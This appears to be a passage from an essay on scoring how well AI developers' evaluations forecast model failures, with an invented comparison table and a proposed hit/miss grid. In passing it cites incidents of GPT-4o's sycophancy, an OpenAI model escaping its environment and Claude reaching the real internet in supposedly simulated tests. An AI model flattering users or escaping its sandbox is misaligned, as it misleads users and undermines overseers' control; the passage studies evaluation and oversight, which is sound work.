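These cases show that evaluations can miss serious failures, but not how often they do. When a developer correctly predicts that a model will not do something, nobody writes an incident report, yet the denominator of an error rate must include those correct predictions. The invented figures below show how misleading a count of incidents can be.

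| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures forecast to be too rare to matter | 400 | 20 |
| Of these, failures that became incidents | 4 | 2 |
| Share of reassuring forecasts that were wrong | 1% | 10% |

Developer A has twice as many incidents, but its reassurances are ten times as reliable. This comparison is still incomplete, because a developer that warned of every possible failure would never give false reassurance, but its warnings would be useless.

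The number of incidents is also uncertain. Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because so many of them encountered it. The institute discovered the July attacks only when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's long-running model tended to reveal its escapes by reporting its results, and that escapes made for other reasons might never be discovered. A company that searches harder and publishes more will also appear to have more failures than a secretive one.

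Anthropic has tried to supply part of the denominator for four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the real internet during tests meant to be simulated. Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. We can't treat four in 9.2 million as the chance of such an incident, because many of those transcripts may have given Claude no opportunity to misbehave. Finding the four known incidents shows only that the scan can detect failures like them.

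A record that could give an error rate would start before release, with a list of possible failures and a forecast rate for each. After release, the developer would measure every item on the list with the same grader, whether or not anyone had complained, and publish the number of conversations or tasks it had examined. Each forecast would then fall into one of four groups:

| | The failure exceeded the stated rate | It did not |
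|---|---|---|
| **Developer forecast that it would** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Developer forecast that it would not** | Miss | Correct reassurance |

The share of failures that the developer predicted is hits / (hits + misses), and the share of its warnings that were wrong is false alarms / (hits + false alarms). Readers could calculate the same shares for a naive baseline. Failures that were on no list need a separate count, because they show what the developer did not think to forecast. Sycophancy in GPT-4o would have belonged in that count, because OpenAI's release process had no test for it, even though the company had discussed the risk.

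Warnings that lead to a fix are the hardest to score, because if the developer removes a fault before release, it never appears in use and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. The developer could keep the unfixed version and later run it in isolation on a sample of real conversations. This would only estimate how that version would have behaved in use, with the errors of any simulation, but it would give some credit to evaluations that prevented a failure.
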